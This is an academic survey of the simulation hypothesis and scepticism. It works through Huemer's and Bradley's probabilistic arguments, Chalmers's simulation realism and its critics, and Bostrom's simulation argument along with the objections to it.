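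Still, our experience cannot count against the copying deceiver. Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, argues that, on some common assumptions, evidence could never show us that we are not brains in vats. Weatherson concludes that anyone who thinks it could has to deny that we should always revise our beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the example, observing our pattern rules out the other 999 kinds of deceiver and can only raise the probability of the one that copies it, so any case against that deceiver has to come from its low prior probability.

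### The same price without a deceiver

The sceptic can point out that a world without a deceiver could also have contained many different experiences. You might have lived on Mars or been an octopus. Suppose we know only that an undeceived world has some law, and that each of the 1,000 patterns is equally likely. We gave the deceiver 10% and the undeceived world 90%, so the undeceived world now has 90% × 1/1,000 = 0.09%. The deceiver has 0.01%, so the odds against the deceiver are still 9 to 1.

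Specifying the law doesn't change this. An undeceived world with exactly our law has a likelihood of 1, but its prior probability is only a thousandth of the 90%. Matching our experience reduces the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we compare them. Someone who compares a deceiver whose behavior is unspecified with a world whose laws are already specified has applied that factor only to the deceiver.

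Huemer accepts that any broad hypothesis makes the details of our experience improbable. He replies that his argument depends only on the general character of that experience, such as our seeming to see lasting objects that behave in regular ways. The sceptic objects that the world itself might have been chaotic, in which case accurate perception would look like static too. Huemer agrees, and adds the assumption that there are lasting objects governed by laws. He says the sceptic already needs this assumption, because the vat, the scientists and their computer are lasting objects. Given the assumption, we should expect orderly experience if our perception is accurate, whereas the scientists could still feed the brain anything.

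If Huemer is right, the two hypotheses give our pattern different probabilities, so those probabilities no longer cancel. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 patterns are orderly, including ours. An undeceived world produces an orderly pattern 90% of the time, so each of the 10 has a probability of 9%. With a deceiver, each pattern still has a probability of 0.1%. Our pattern is then 90 times more probable without a deceiver, and the odds against the deceiver rise from 9:1 to 810:1.

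These figures depend on treating the deceiver's choices as equally likely, and such assumptions are known to give different answers depending on which quantity they are applied to. Huemer discusses a traveller who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed between 50 and 100 miles per hour is equally likely, it is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because speed explains duration. For the same reason, he thinks we should spread our probabilities over the characteristics of the scientists that explain the brain's experiences, rather than over the experiences themselves.

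Huemer's comparison with random images works well against a demon who invents each experience separately, but it is much less persuasive against a simulator who computes physics. Random images look like static because each pixel is chosen separately. Someone who simulates a world normally writes rules and has a computer apply them at every step, which will produce regularities of some kind, as laws of nature do.

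Huemer also argues that most equipment the scientists might use would suffer from faults and delays, and that most programmers would make mistakes that the brain would notice. This is a difficulty for the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. In a simulation that includes its inhabitants' brains, however, a slow computer would slow their thoughts along with everything else, so they would notice no delay. A mistake that the program repeated consistently would look to them like a law of nature. Occasional faults could still reveal the simulation. A perfect simulation has none by definition, so anyone who believes in one must count the absence of faults as an added assumption.

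### Whether a computer makes the world more complicated

Even if the simulation hypothesis and ordinary physics are penalized equally for being made to match our experience, the simulation hypothesis still adds a computer and its makers. It seems natural to consider the simpler hypothesis more probable. This would give us an independent reason to reject a simulator, which the success of physics does not.

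Which hypothesis is simpler depends on what we count. Huemer remarks in his reply to readers that the real-world hypothesis has to include giraffes and Mount Rushmore to explain our experience of them, while the vat hypothesis includes only scientists and equipment. By that count the vat hypothesis is simpler, and a partial simulation may be as well. A perfect simulation is not simpler, because the machine has to compute every giraffe down to its atoms, and we also have to count the machine and the world that contains it.

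Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, examines two ways of turning simplicity into probability. The first starts from the fact that there is a simplest hypothesis but no most complicated one. A world might contain no simulations, one layer of them, simulations within simulations, and so on endlessly. The probabilities of these possibilities must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink. Bradley argues that the only non-arbitrary way to assign them is to give the highest probability to the world with no simulations.

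This argument favours a world without simulations over a world with any particular number of layers, but it doesn't determine by how much. If each additional layer halved the probability, the world without simulations would have a probability of 50%. If each additional layer reduced it by only a tenth, that world would have 10%, and worlds with simulations would together have the other 90%. The chance that we are simulated would be lower than 90%, because some people in those worlds would live in base reality, but it could still be quite high.

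The second argument is that hypotheses with more parts come in more versions. Bradley gives the example of whether Newton's laws hold. If there is only one universe, they either hold or they don't. If there is also a simulated universe, there are four possibilities: the laws hold in both universes, in the first only, in the second only or in neither. If we give each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and split it equally among its versions, each version of the one-universe hypothesis gets 1/4 and each version of the two-universe hypothesis gets 1/8.

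The support is limited here too, because the probabilities of the four versions with a simulation still add up to 1/2, even though each is less probable than each version without one. The division therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether there is any simulator at all. Bradley concludes that such considerations favour the real world only slightly, and that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

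### Simulators who imitate their own world

Simulators might want to copy their own world, which would make our experience much less surprising, but Huemer doubts that this motive is likely. He lists other things that scientists might want from a brain in a vat, including pleasure, art, comedy, moral improvement and the sensation of purple. He thinks many of these goals make more sense than creating a perfectly realistic simulation of an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century.

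The economist Bryan Caplan objected that in fiction, people mainly use a brain in a vat to simulate reality. He thought the case against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis depended entirely on giving the real world a high prior probability. Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that writers choose realistic simulations because they make good stories, not because they are likely.

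Huemer and Caplan disagree about how common the motive is, but it doesn't have to be very common to make a difference. In the example with 1,000 patterns, a fifth of simulators might copy the laws of their own world while the rest choose a pattern at random. A world without a simulator has a 9% chance of producing our pattern, so a simulator who copies such a world has the same chance. The likelihood of our pattern given a simulator is then (1/5 × 9%) + (4/5 × 0.1%), or 1.88%. That makes our pattern about 5 times as probable without a simulator as with one, compared with 90 times when every simulator chose at random. If all simulators copied their own world, our pattern would be equally probable with or without a simulator.

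If a given share of simulators copy their own laws, the penalty for matching our experience is at most 1 divided by that share. Even if only one simulator in a hundred did so, the penalty would be at most 100, however many patterns were possible.

Copying also removes the penalty in Bradley's second argument. If simulators always gave their simulation the laws of their own universe, Newton's laws would hold in both universes or in neither. Each of those two possibilities would have a probability of 1/4, the same as each of the two possibilities for a single universe. A finite universe probably could not contain a complete copy of itself, but it could contain a smaller universe with the same laws.

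Even if simulators have a motive to copy their own laws of physics, the simulation hypothesis still adds a layer to the world, because it requires a computer to run the copy. Bradley's first argument therefore still counts against the hypothesis, though by an unknown amount. Copying the laws of physics also doesn't explain why the simulation contains lives like ours, in a society that cannot yet build such simulations.

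It is hard to estimate from our experience alone what share of simulators copy their own world. The only simulators we know are human, and they make both models of galaxies and weather that approximate our physical laws and games with dragons. Bostrom's simulation argument instead uses evidence about what technology will make possible and how many simulated people there are likely to be.

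## A simulation that computes all of physics exactly

Two hypotheses that make all the same predictions can still differ about almost everything, as the demon hypothesis and common sense seem to. They can also differ about very little, as with Newton's universe at rest and the same universe in uniform motion. Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation and its unsimulated counterpart differ much less than most people expect. In his view, both contain tables, hands and germs, and they differ in what underlies physics and how the universe came to exist.

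### Three claims about the world

In his 2003 paper on *The Matrix*, Chalmers argues that, for someone whose mind is outside the simulation, having always lived in it amounts to the truth of three claims:

- Physics rests on computation. Beneath quarks and electrons there is a level of bits, and an algorithm operating on the bits produces everything physicists observe.
- Beings outside our space and time created it and everything in it.
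- Our minds are also outside our space and time, but they exchange signals with it.

He adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world.

None of these claims gives you a reason to doubt that you have hands. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have both proposed versions of the first. If they are right, electrons are made of something more basic, but they still exist, just as molecules do. Many religious people believe the second claim without doubting that tables exist. Accepting it would overturn only a few beliefs, such as atheism or the belief that all of reality began with the Big Bang. Descartes held something like the third claim and still thought he had a body. Chalmers reasons that if none of the claims gives you a reason to doubt that hands and tables exist, all three together don't either.

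He then has to show that the claims are equivalent to the hypothesis that you have always been connected to a simulation. If the claims are true, your mind exchanges signals with physical processes that consist of computation, and someone designed that computation as a simulation, so you are connected to a designed simulation. Conversely, if you have always been connected to one, everything you have ever called physical consists of computation, someone outside the physical world made it, and your mind is not part of that world. So under the hypothesis you still have hands, and they consist of computation.

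This reasoning applies to people thinking about their own world. If we ran a simulation, we would be right to say that its inhabitants have only virtual hands, because our word "hand" refers to hands like ours. But if we are in a simulation ourselves, our word has always referred to things made of bits, so we do have hands.

### When the computer also runs our minds

The third claim fits *The Matrix*, in which human brains lie in pods outside the simulation. But a simulated surgeon who opens a simulated skull ought to find a brain there too. Chalmers suggests that the outer brain and the simulated brain would go through the same states in step, because they start alike and receive the same inputs. If chance affected how either brain worked, the simulators would need some way to keep them matched.

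A perfect simulation of physics also computes brains. If computation is enough for a mind, minds will arise inside the simulation, so the simulators don't need the pods. The third claim is then unnecessary, leaving only the claims that physics rests on computation and that someone created it. Chalmers expects this version to be much easier to build, because nobody has to look after a separate brain for each inhabitant.

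Some theories of consciousness may rule this version out. Panpsychism, for example, holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that if panpsychism or a related view is true, we may be able to live in a simulation only as brains in vats. In that case, the third claim cannot be dropped.

The simulation hypothesis and the unsimulated-world hypothesis differ over whether someone designed a computation that produces our world. Neither of the other two claims, that the universe consists of bits and that it has a creator, separates them by itself. A universe might consist of bits that nobody programmed, and a god might create a universe without using a computer. The unsimulated-world hypothesis is compatible with both, since it rules out only a designed computer that produces physics.

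### Photons that consist of bits

A common objection is that a simulation of something is not the thing itself. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't get the computer room wet. Chalmers answers with two principles. First, any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could underlie physics, because it has an element for every particle and the elements change as the particles do. Second, it doesn't matter what carries out the computation, or why. If physicists found bits beneath atoms and then learned what was processing the bits, they would not conclude that atoms don't exist. Chalmers also requires that the computation cause our experiences in the right way. A storm on a forecaster's computer doesn't do this, so for us it is only a simulation.

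Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, gives a shorter argument:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The photon role is everything that photons do according to physics. A photon of green light, for example, carries about 2.3 electronvolts of energy, and freeing an electron from the surface of the metal caesium takes about 2.1. When caesium absorbs the photon, an electron can escape with up to 0.2 electronvolts left over. In a perfect simulation, a pattern of bits encodes the photon. When it reaches the pattern for the caesium, the program deletes the photon's pattern and updates an electron's pattern so that the electron leaves with up to 0.2 electronvolts. The program also moves simulated light at the right speed and makes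 it stimulate simulated eyes. Physicists discovered photons through effects like these, not by finding out what photons consist of. If a pattern of bits has all the same effects, physics gives no reason to deny that it is a photon.

Chalmers extends this reasoning to all of physics using structuralism, the view that physical theories describe only the pattern of relations and causes in the world. A perfect simulation has the same pattern as its unsimulated counterpart. So if structuralism is right and our theories are true in the unsimulated universe, they are also true in the simulated one.

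The pattern has to include real causes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested that people in the Matrix would be wrong to believe that germs cause disease. Chalmers replies that the bits for the germ really change the bits for the patient, through the workings of the computer. He also requires that the computer would have responded correctly if its earlier states had been different. A film of an epidemic would fail this test, because removing the germs from one frame would not change the next.

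Simulation realism is the view that the objects around us are real even if we live in a simulation. Chalmers (2022) uses it in *Reality+* to answer the sceptic, arguing that even if we can't know whether we are in a simulation, there are tables either way. Defenders of common sense usually try to show that ordinary objects explain our experience better than a computer does. If simulation realism is right, they don't need to show this, because both explanations imply that there are tables. Of the scenarios Chalmers considers, he thinks only one would clearly make most of our beliefs about the world false, namely that our experiences have no cause and are orderly by sheer coincidence.

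The argument is less reassuring about a partial simulation. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman unknowingly lives on a television set, where the tables are real but much of what he believes about the world outside is false. Chalmers thinks we would soon get used to discovering that we had always lived in a complete simulation, but that discovering we were in Truman's position might drive us insane.

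A reviewer in The Philosopher asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Descartes' demon, which would make tables real objects made of parts of the demon's consciousness. Chalmers largely accepts this. In his 2003 paper he says that if the demon works out our experiences by simulating an entire world in his head, that world exists. Calling this demon a deceiver seems odd, mostly because we imagine a demon who invents each experience separately. Such a demon would not have created the causal pattern the argument requires.

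### Distance inside a computer

Space is harder to account for than photons. Two cups a metre apart on a simulated table may correspond to bits in neighbouring memory cells or at opposite ends of a building. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke raised objections about space in commentaries on *Reality+*, and Chalmers replied in *The Simulation Hypothesis* in 2024.

Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial relations. We know what it is for one cup to be beside another, and this is more than knowing that some relation plays a certain role. A brain in a vat is acquainted with the same relations, but the things it applies them to don't stand in those relations, so its beliefs are false.

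Chalmers agrees that something in the brain's experience is false, but says the same is true of ours. We see an apple as if a simple quality of redness covered its surface. Science has found no such quality, but it is still true that apples are red, because they have the physical properties that make them look red. We also experience space as a single container that is the same for everyone. This conflicts with relativity, but it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Chalmers thinks our ordinary judgments about space would be true in a simulation for the same reason.

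Horgan accepts an account of this kind for colour but not for space. He thinks that the space we experience is the space we live in, and that digital relations are the wrong kind of thing for our judgments about space to refer to. Relativity is a weak precedent for what Chalmers needs, because it makes the distance between the cups depend on how an observer is moving but doesn't replace distance with something that isn't spatial. A better precedent is the idea, which some physicists take seriously, that space arises from something more basic that isn't spatial. If they confirmed it, they would hardly conclude that there was no distance between the cups. But the idea remains speculative, and Horgan could insist that confirming it would show that our beliefs about space had been false.

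Peacocke rejects the claim that space is whatever plays the space role. For Chalmers, this role has three conditions. Things move through space continuously, nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, and things at a given distance tend to look that far away. Peacocke imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which the events are sounds. A sound affects only sounds close to it in pitch, and it can drift from one pitch to another as a hurricane drifts across a map. Pitch then meets the conditions about motion and interaction, but it is not a dimension of space. So only the condition about experience could distinguish space from pitch, and Peacocke thinks we can't say which experiences are spatial without already relying on the idea of space.

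Chalmers replies by asking what we would say if we discovered that our own world was like this. Suppose that what we call height has always been pitch, and that differences in pitch make things look higher or lower. He thinks we would conclude that we had discovered what height is, not that nothing is above anything else. He is less sure what we should say if pitch has no effect on how things look. As for the circularity, he thinks we can recognise a spatial experience without a theory of what space is.

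Things in a perfect simulation look near or far to its inhabitants just as they do to us, so Peacocke's example is not a counterexample to simulation realism. But if the condition about experience is essential, what counts as space depends partly on conscious experience. Chalmers acknowledges that physicists who want to derive space from something non-spatial would prefer a definition that leaves experience out.

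### Seeing a cube

Peacocke also argues that we can know we are not in a simulation. He says that when you see a cube, your evidence is that you are seeing a cube, not merely that you seem to see one. If he is right that simulated cubes are not cubes, nobody in a simulation has this evidence. The two hypotheses would then predict different evidence even though they predict the same experiences.

A simulation realist can answer that people in a simulation see real cubes too. Chalmers also gives a reply that doesn't assume realism. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that a random half of the world's people have just unknowingly taken a drug and are now hallucinating normal surroundings. If you seem to see a cat, you should be only 50% confident that it is there, even if you are one of the people who see normally. Similarly, if you knew that 90% of people with experiences like yours were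 in simulations, seeing a cube should not convince you that you were one of the other 10%.

The reply works only if we have reason to think simulations are common. Without such a reason, we are like someone who has never heard of the drug and can reasonably trust their eyes. Chalmers says he relies on the simulation argument to make the possibility serious, so if that argument fails, Peacocke's argument is harder to dismiss.

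### Words that apply in both worlds

Chalmers accepts that some words, such as "friend", mean the same to a simulated person as they do to us, whereas "hair" refers to whatever the speaker has always called hair. People in a simulation can have friends, so their beliefs about having friends can still be true.

Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, objects that other words of this kind do cause trouble. Suppose a brain has spent its whole life in a vat in Tucson, Arizona. It can't think about Tucson, because the name refers to a particular place and the brain has no suitable connection with that place. But "desert" and "city" seem to apply to anything that works as a desert or a city, in any world. So if the brain believes it is not in a desert city, its belief seems to be false.

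A simulation realist might reply that the brain's word "city" covers only cities made of bits. Hanley answers that the world containing the vat may itself be a simulation. Its cities would then also be made of bits, so the brain's word would cover them and the belief would be false again. Since we can't tell how many levels of simulation are above us, we can't rule out being in this position.

Chalmers's reply to a similar worry suggests an answer. Suppose Descartes was right and your mind is outside space. An angel looking at your mind would see no sunshine on it, but you would still be right to think you were out in the sun, because your body is. In the same way, whether you are in a desert city may depend on where your simulated body is, not on where whatever runs your mind is located. If the computer runs your mind too, there is no brain in Tucson.

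This doesn't answer another of Hanley's examples. The brain might believe that there is no world in which it is in a vat, and that belief is false whatever "city" means. But simulation realism was never meant to defend beliefs about whether we are in a simulation, and the brain can still be right that it has hands even if it is wrong about the vat.

### Whether any difference remains

A verificationist can go further than Chalmers and deny any difference between living in a perfect simulation and living in an unsimulated world. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a forum post, defends a strong form of this view on which, with some caveats, beliefs are meaningless if they don't constrain what we expect to observe. By this standard, both the claim that a computer is producing our physics and its denial are meaningless.

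The philosopher O. K. Bouwsma reached a similar conclusion about Descartes' demon in 1949. If the demon makes flowers out of paper, we can touch them and find out, so they are an illusion. But if he creates flowers that no human sense could tell from real ones, Bouwsma thought, he has deceived no one, because people don't call that an illusion. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers answers that we understand what an undiscoverable illusion would be.

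Bouwsma and Chalmers agree that the victims are not deceived about flowers, but for different reasons. Chalmers holds that there are flowers in a simulation because something outside our minds has the right pattern of causes. If the same experiences had arisen by coincidence, there would be no flowers. A strict verificationist can't draw this distinction, because nobody could observe the difference.

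The claim that someone created our world is a good test of verificationism. Suppose we build a perfect simulation of a small universe, and an astronomer in it says, "Someone made our world." We know she is right because we wrote the program. But nothing she could observe would count for or against her claim, so according to strong verificationism it is meaningless, even though we would be stating a fact we can check if we said that someone made her world. Chalmers notes a similar split in the case of the demon. We might have good evidence that other people are a demon's victims, but the thought that we are victims ourselves seems meaningless to a verificationist.

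It is hard to believe that a statement about an event can be true for the people who carried it out but meaningless for the people it produced. A verificationist could avoid this result by allowing anyone's possible observations to count as verification, including those of people outside the simulation. The astronomer's statement would then be meaningful, but so would the claim that someone made our own world, and verificationism would no longer be a reason to dismiss the simulation hypothesis.

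The two worlds differ under structuralism too. Physicists describe the same pattern in both, but in a simulated world that pattern belongs to a larger one that includes a computer and the people who built it.

Consciousness raises a similar problem for verificationism. Whether your friends are conscious may make no difference to anything you observe, but it matters a great deal to you and to them. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might fill a world with people who have no minds, to save effort or to avoid causing suffering. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously because he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. Daniel Stoljar has argued that these two positions conflict, but Chalmers denies this in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*. Chalmers also believes that simulated brains are conscious. If he is right,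 a perfect simulation contains as many conscious people as its unsimulated counterpart.

### Whether it is a scientific hypothesis

Chalmers described the simulation hypothesis as a thought experiment about how reality could be. He doesn't claim that physics supports it, and told Nautilus in 2022, "I'm not putting it forward as a scientific hypothesis right now." He considers only imperfect versions testable.

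Champagne (2026) argues in *The Virtual isn't Real* that the hypothesis seems plausible largely because its supporters can answer almost any objection by imagining a more sophisticated simulation. This criticism barely weakens Chalmers's argument about tables and hands, which assumes a perfect simulation and asks what would be true if we lived in one.

Chalmers also told Nautilus that he sees the hypothesis as roughly continuous with discoveries such as quantum mechanics, which have shown that the world is very different underneath from how it looks. The comparison fits in that both concern what ordinary objects are ultimately made of. But physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it correctly predicted results that earlier theories got wrong, and the hypothesis of a perfect simulation makes no new predictions.

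## Simulations of ancestors and the argument from their number

A hypothesis that makes no new predictions can still become more probable. If a reliable survey found that 90% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, you would have reason to think that you do too, even though nothing in your own experience had changed. Nobody can carry out such a survey, so Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, tried to estimate its result from what computers may one day be able to do.

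### The cost of simulating human history

Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman, or technologically mature, once it has developed most of the technology we can already show to be physically possible. Such a civilization might run ancestor simulations, which recreate the mental lives of everyone who lived before it reached that stage.

The argument requires the simulated people to be conscious, since otherwise you could not be one of them. Bostrom assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He doesn't assume that behaving like a person would be enough. He doesn't argue for his assumption, but notes that many philosophers accept it. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 respondents gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible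 in principle. Bostrom needs the slightly stronger claim that a detailed copy of a human brain would be such a system.

Bostrom then estimates how much computation this would take. Engineers have reproduced one function of the retina, and scaling up from it gives about 10^14 operations per second for a whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10^16 to 10^17. He multiplies these figures by 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds a year, and concludes that simulating the mental history of humanity would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. His figures actually multiply out to about 15 times as much, but the difference hardly matters because a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. It would need only 15 millionths of a second for even the corrected upper figure. This estimate does not address whether simulators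 could find the energy.

Simulating the world around the brains takes much less computation, because the simulation is partial and can leave out, for example, the inside of the Earth. The simulators may have to track every logic element of simulated computers, because people check their results. Bostrom thinks that computing the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless someone discovers radically new physics. His argument therefore gives much more support to partial simulations good enough to fool their inhabitants than to a perfect one.

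### The fraction of people in simulations

Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become mature, f_I the fraction of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of those runs. If H people live in an average civilization before it matures, then for every H unsimulated people there are f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

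f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose that 10% of civilizations mature, 1% of those run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. That makes 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one, so the fraction of histories that are simulated is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If each runs only 100, there is one simulated history for every ten unsimulated ones, and the fraction falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

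Bostrom thinks that N would be enormous, because a mature civilization could run a vast number of simulations with a tiny share of its computing power. If N were a trillion, the fraction could be as low as a half only if f_P × f_I were one in a trillion. That would be the case if, for example, one civilization in a million matured and one mature civilization in a million ran simulations. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

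- Almost no civilizations at our level become mature.
- Almost no mature civilizations run ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Mature civilizations might abstain because they think it is wrong to create people who will suffer, or because they lose interest. Bostrom points out that nearly all of them would have to abstain, and also stop any wealthy individuals who disagreed. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, argues that they will abstain because a civilization that runs simulations might itself be simulated, and its simulators might shut it down to save computing power. In *The Simulation Argument*, an annotated list of the debate, Bostrom replies that a few exceptions would be enough. If 10% of civilizations mature and only one mature civilization in a million takes the risk, but runs a trillion simulations, there are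 still 100,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated one.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among them. He now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, partly because one would suggest more precision than he has.

The formula counts people rather than simulations, which is relevant to Helton's worry that simulators might fill a world with people who have no minds. Chalmers compares one simulation of a billion conscious people with a million simulations that each contain only one conscious person. The first simulation contains a thousand times as many conscious people as the other million combined.

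### Civilizations of unequal size

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports a gap in the formula. H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations have about as many people before they mature as other civilizations have in their entire history. Suppose there are two civilizations. One has 100 trillion people over its history and never runs a simulation. The other matures after 100 billion people have lived, then simulates that history 100 times. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 98%, but there are 10 trillion simulated people and just over 100 trillion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is about 9%.

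One repair is to assume that the sizes don't differ by an astronomical factor, say more than a million. If civilizations that run simulations have 100 billion people before they mature, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion people to violate this assumption. With a constant population of 20 billion, that would take about 100 million years, and Bostrom and Kulczycki expect a species like ours to die out or mature long before then. Smaller differences don't matter if there are enough simulations. In the example, running a million simulations instead of 100 would raise the true fraction to 99.9%.

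Their other repair is to count only people at our point in history. Suppose you are number one billion when all people are ranked by how close their births were to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one person with that rank, however long it lasts. If both civilizations in the example invented the processor, two unsimulated people and 100 simulated people have your rank, so the simulated fraction is again 98%.

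*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* describes further errors in both repaired versions, found while trying to write them out in formal logic. It argues that the corrected versions are much less impressive, and that the originals owe some of their appeal to vague words about size. This vagueness matters in the earlier example, where neither 10% nor 1% is especially close to zero, yet with 100 simulations per civilization only 9% of people are simulated.

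### An undetectable sequence of DNA

Bostrom gets from a fraction to a probability with what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, you should assign probability x to being simulated.

He supports it with an example from genetics. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence that has no known effect on their bodies or minds. Unless you have had your DNA tested, you should think there is a 60% chance that you carry it. This holds even though the carriers all have different lives, because nothing about their lives is connected with the sequence.

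This is how a hypothesis can gain probability even when your own observations would be the same either way. If geneticists revised the figure from 60% to 90%, you should raise your probability to 90%, although you would look and feel the same. Laudan and Leplin described this kind of indirect support. But geneticists can test people and count the carriers, whereas nobody can count simulated people, so Bostrom has to rely on a forecast.

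He also asks what would happen if everyone bet on whether they were simulated. If nearly everyone is, nearly everyone who bets on being simulated wins. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that we may belong to an early generation that will create the simulations later. We may, but most people who guess this about themselves will be wrong. If 100% of people were simulated, you could deduce that you were, so it would be strange if your confidence did not approach certainty as the fraction approached 100%.

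The principle applies only to the question of which person you are. It doesn't require you to assign equal probabilities to two hypotheses whenever you know nothing about them, so Bostrom thinks it avoids problems like the one in Huemer's traveller example, where spreading probability evenly over speeds gives a different answer from spreading it evenly over durations.

Some critics reject even this limited principle. *Against Self-Location* (2024) holds that high and low confidence in being simulated are equally permissible, so the simulation argument establishes little. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) notes that such principles sometimes lead to successful predictions in thermodynamics, but that physics cannot tell you what to believe about being simulated. The betting example is a fair reply to the claim that any level of confidence is permissible, because it is hard to recommend a rule that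 makes nearly everyone wrong. But the example helps only if we know that nearly everyone is simulated.

Crawford raises a different problem in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). According to some cosmological models, random fluctuations in the very distant future will produce isolated brains with experiences like ours, and these will outnumber both ordinary and simulated people. Reasoning like Bostrom's would then imply that you are probably one of those brains. Crawford concludes that the reasoning is faulty. Bostrom would rather reject the models, and he says most cosmologists now do.

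An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, and the fraction who are simulated is then undefined. Bostrom proposes counting the people inside a sphere around the computer in base reality and letting the sphere grow without limit. Cosmologists need a similar rule to predict what a typical observer sees in an infinite multiverse.

### Evidence about the fate of civilizations

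The three propositions connect the simulation hypothesis to things we can investigate. Suppose we give each a probability of one third, and our civilization then comes close to maturity without meeting any serious danger. Suppose also that this outcome had a probability of 20% if almost all civilizations fail, and 60% under each of the other two propositions. The probability that almost all fail then drops to 14%. The other two, one of which is the simulation hypothesis, each rise by about ten percentage points to 43%.

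The simulation hypothesis would become less probable if we discovered a danger that was hard for any civilization to avoid. Suppose this discovery had a probability of 60% if almost all civilizations fail, and 20% under each of the other hypotheses. The probability of the simulation hypothesis would then fall from 33% to 20%.

Both calculations assume that what we learn about our own civilization also applies to the civilizations in base reality. Birch objects to this assumption, as discussed below.

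### Whether real objects count as evidence

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, is willing to grant that most people like us are simulated, but he denies that you must therefore believe you are. One reason he gives is externalism about evidence, the view behind Peacocke's argument about the cube. On this view, your evidence includes the objects you perceive. If a simulated dagger isn't a dagger, simulated people don't have your evidence, so it doesn't matter how many of them share your experiences.

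Chalmers answers with more cases like the hallucination drug. Suppose you know that 90% of the zebras on display in zoos are holograms, but you cannot tell them from living animals. Even if the zebra you are looking at is real, you should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. The same holds if the holograms fill every zoo in nine out of ten countries and you don't know which kind of country you are in. Chalmers then replaces countries with worlds. If you know that all the tables in nine out of ten worlds are simulated, seeing a table should not persuade you that your world is an exception.

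Most externalists can accept this, because they allow other evidence to override what you perceive. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a more radical view, on which you may still know you are seeing a zebra, but even she thinks it would be unreasonable to believe it. The hologram example is therefore a strong answer to Weatherson, who grants the high fraction, but not to someone who doubts the fraction is high.

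Weatherson also asks why the indifference principle should apply to being simulated and not to stranger properties. He imagines a rational person called Rat, who knows that 90% of people are simulated. One evening she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are human and have had an evening like that, or simulated and have not. Hardly anyone has had such an evening, so about 90% of people are sumans. If Rat applies the principle to both properties, she will be 90% confident that she is simulated and 90% confident that she is a suman. Both can be true only if the evening never happened, so she must be at least 80% confident that it didn't, although she knows that it did.

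The natural reply is that Rat has information about her evening that bears on whether she is a suman. Weatherson responds that it may also bear on whether she is simulated. Bostrom needs such evenings to be about equally common among simulated and unsimulated people. We have no reason to think they are more common among unsimulated people, but that is not a reason to think they are equally common. In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replies that Weatherson misread the principle.

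Weatherson is right that this is an assumption. It would hold by definition in a perfect copy of an unsimulated world, but the makers of partial simulations can choose whom to simulate. Bostrom suggests that they might prefer famous people, which would give celebrities an extra reason to think they are simulated and the rest of us a slight reason to think we are not. That slight reason would matter little if simulated people greatly outnumbered unsimulated ones. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and lives like yours make up a ten times larger share of unsimulated lives than of simulated ones, the odds that you are simulated are still 100 to 1.

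### Trusting science about computers but not about hands

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom is sceptical only where it suits the argument. Bostrom relies on scientific findings about the limits of computers to estimate how many simulations a mature civilization could run. But he has to assume that we have no good evidence of being flesh and blood in order to apply the indifference principle. Our evidence that we have human hands seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers. If we are simulated, the physics we have studied may apply only inside the simulation.

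Bostrom answers that at least one of his three propositions is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, then base reality permits simulations and the third proposition is true. If we are not, then our evidence about computing is reliable and the original argument applies.

Birch had already considered a reply of this kind and objected that even if you are simulated, it doesn't follow that most people are. Your simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate you, so there might be very few simulated people. It follows only that either you are simulated or the figures we have worked out are correct.

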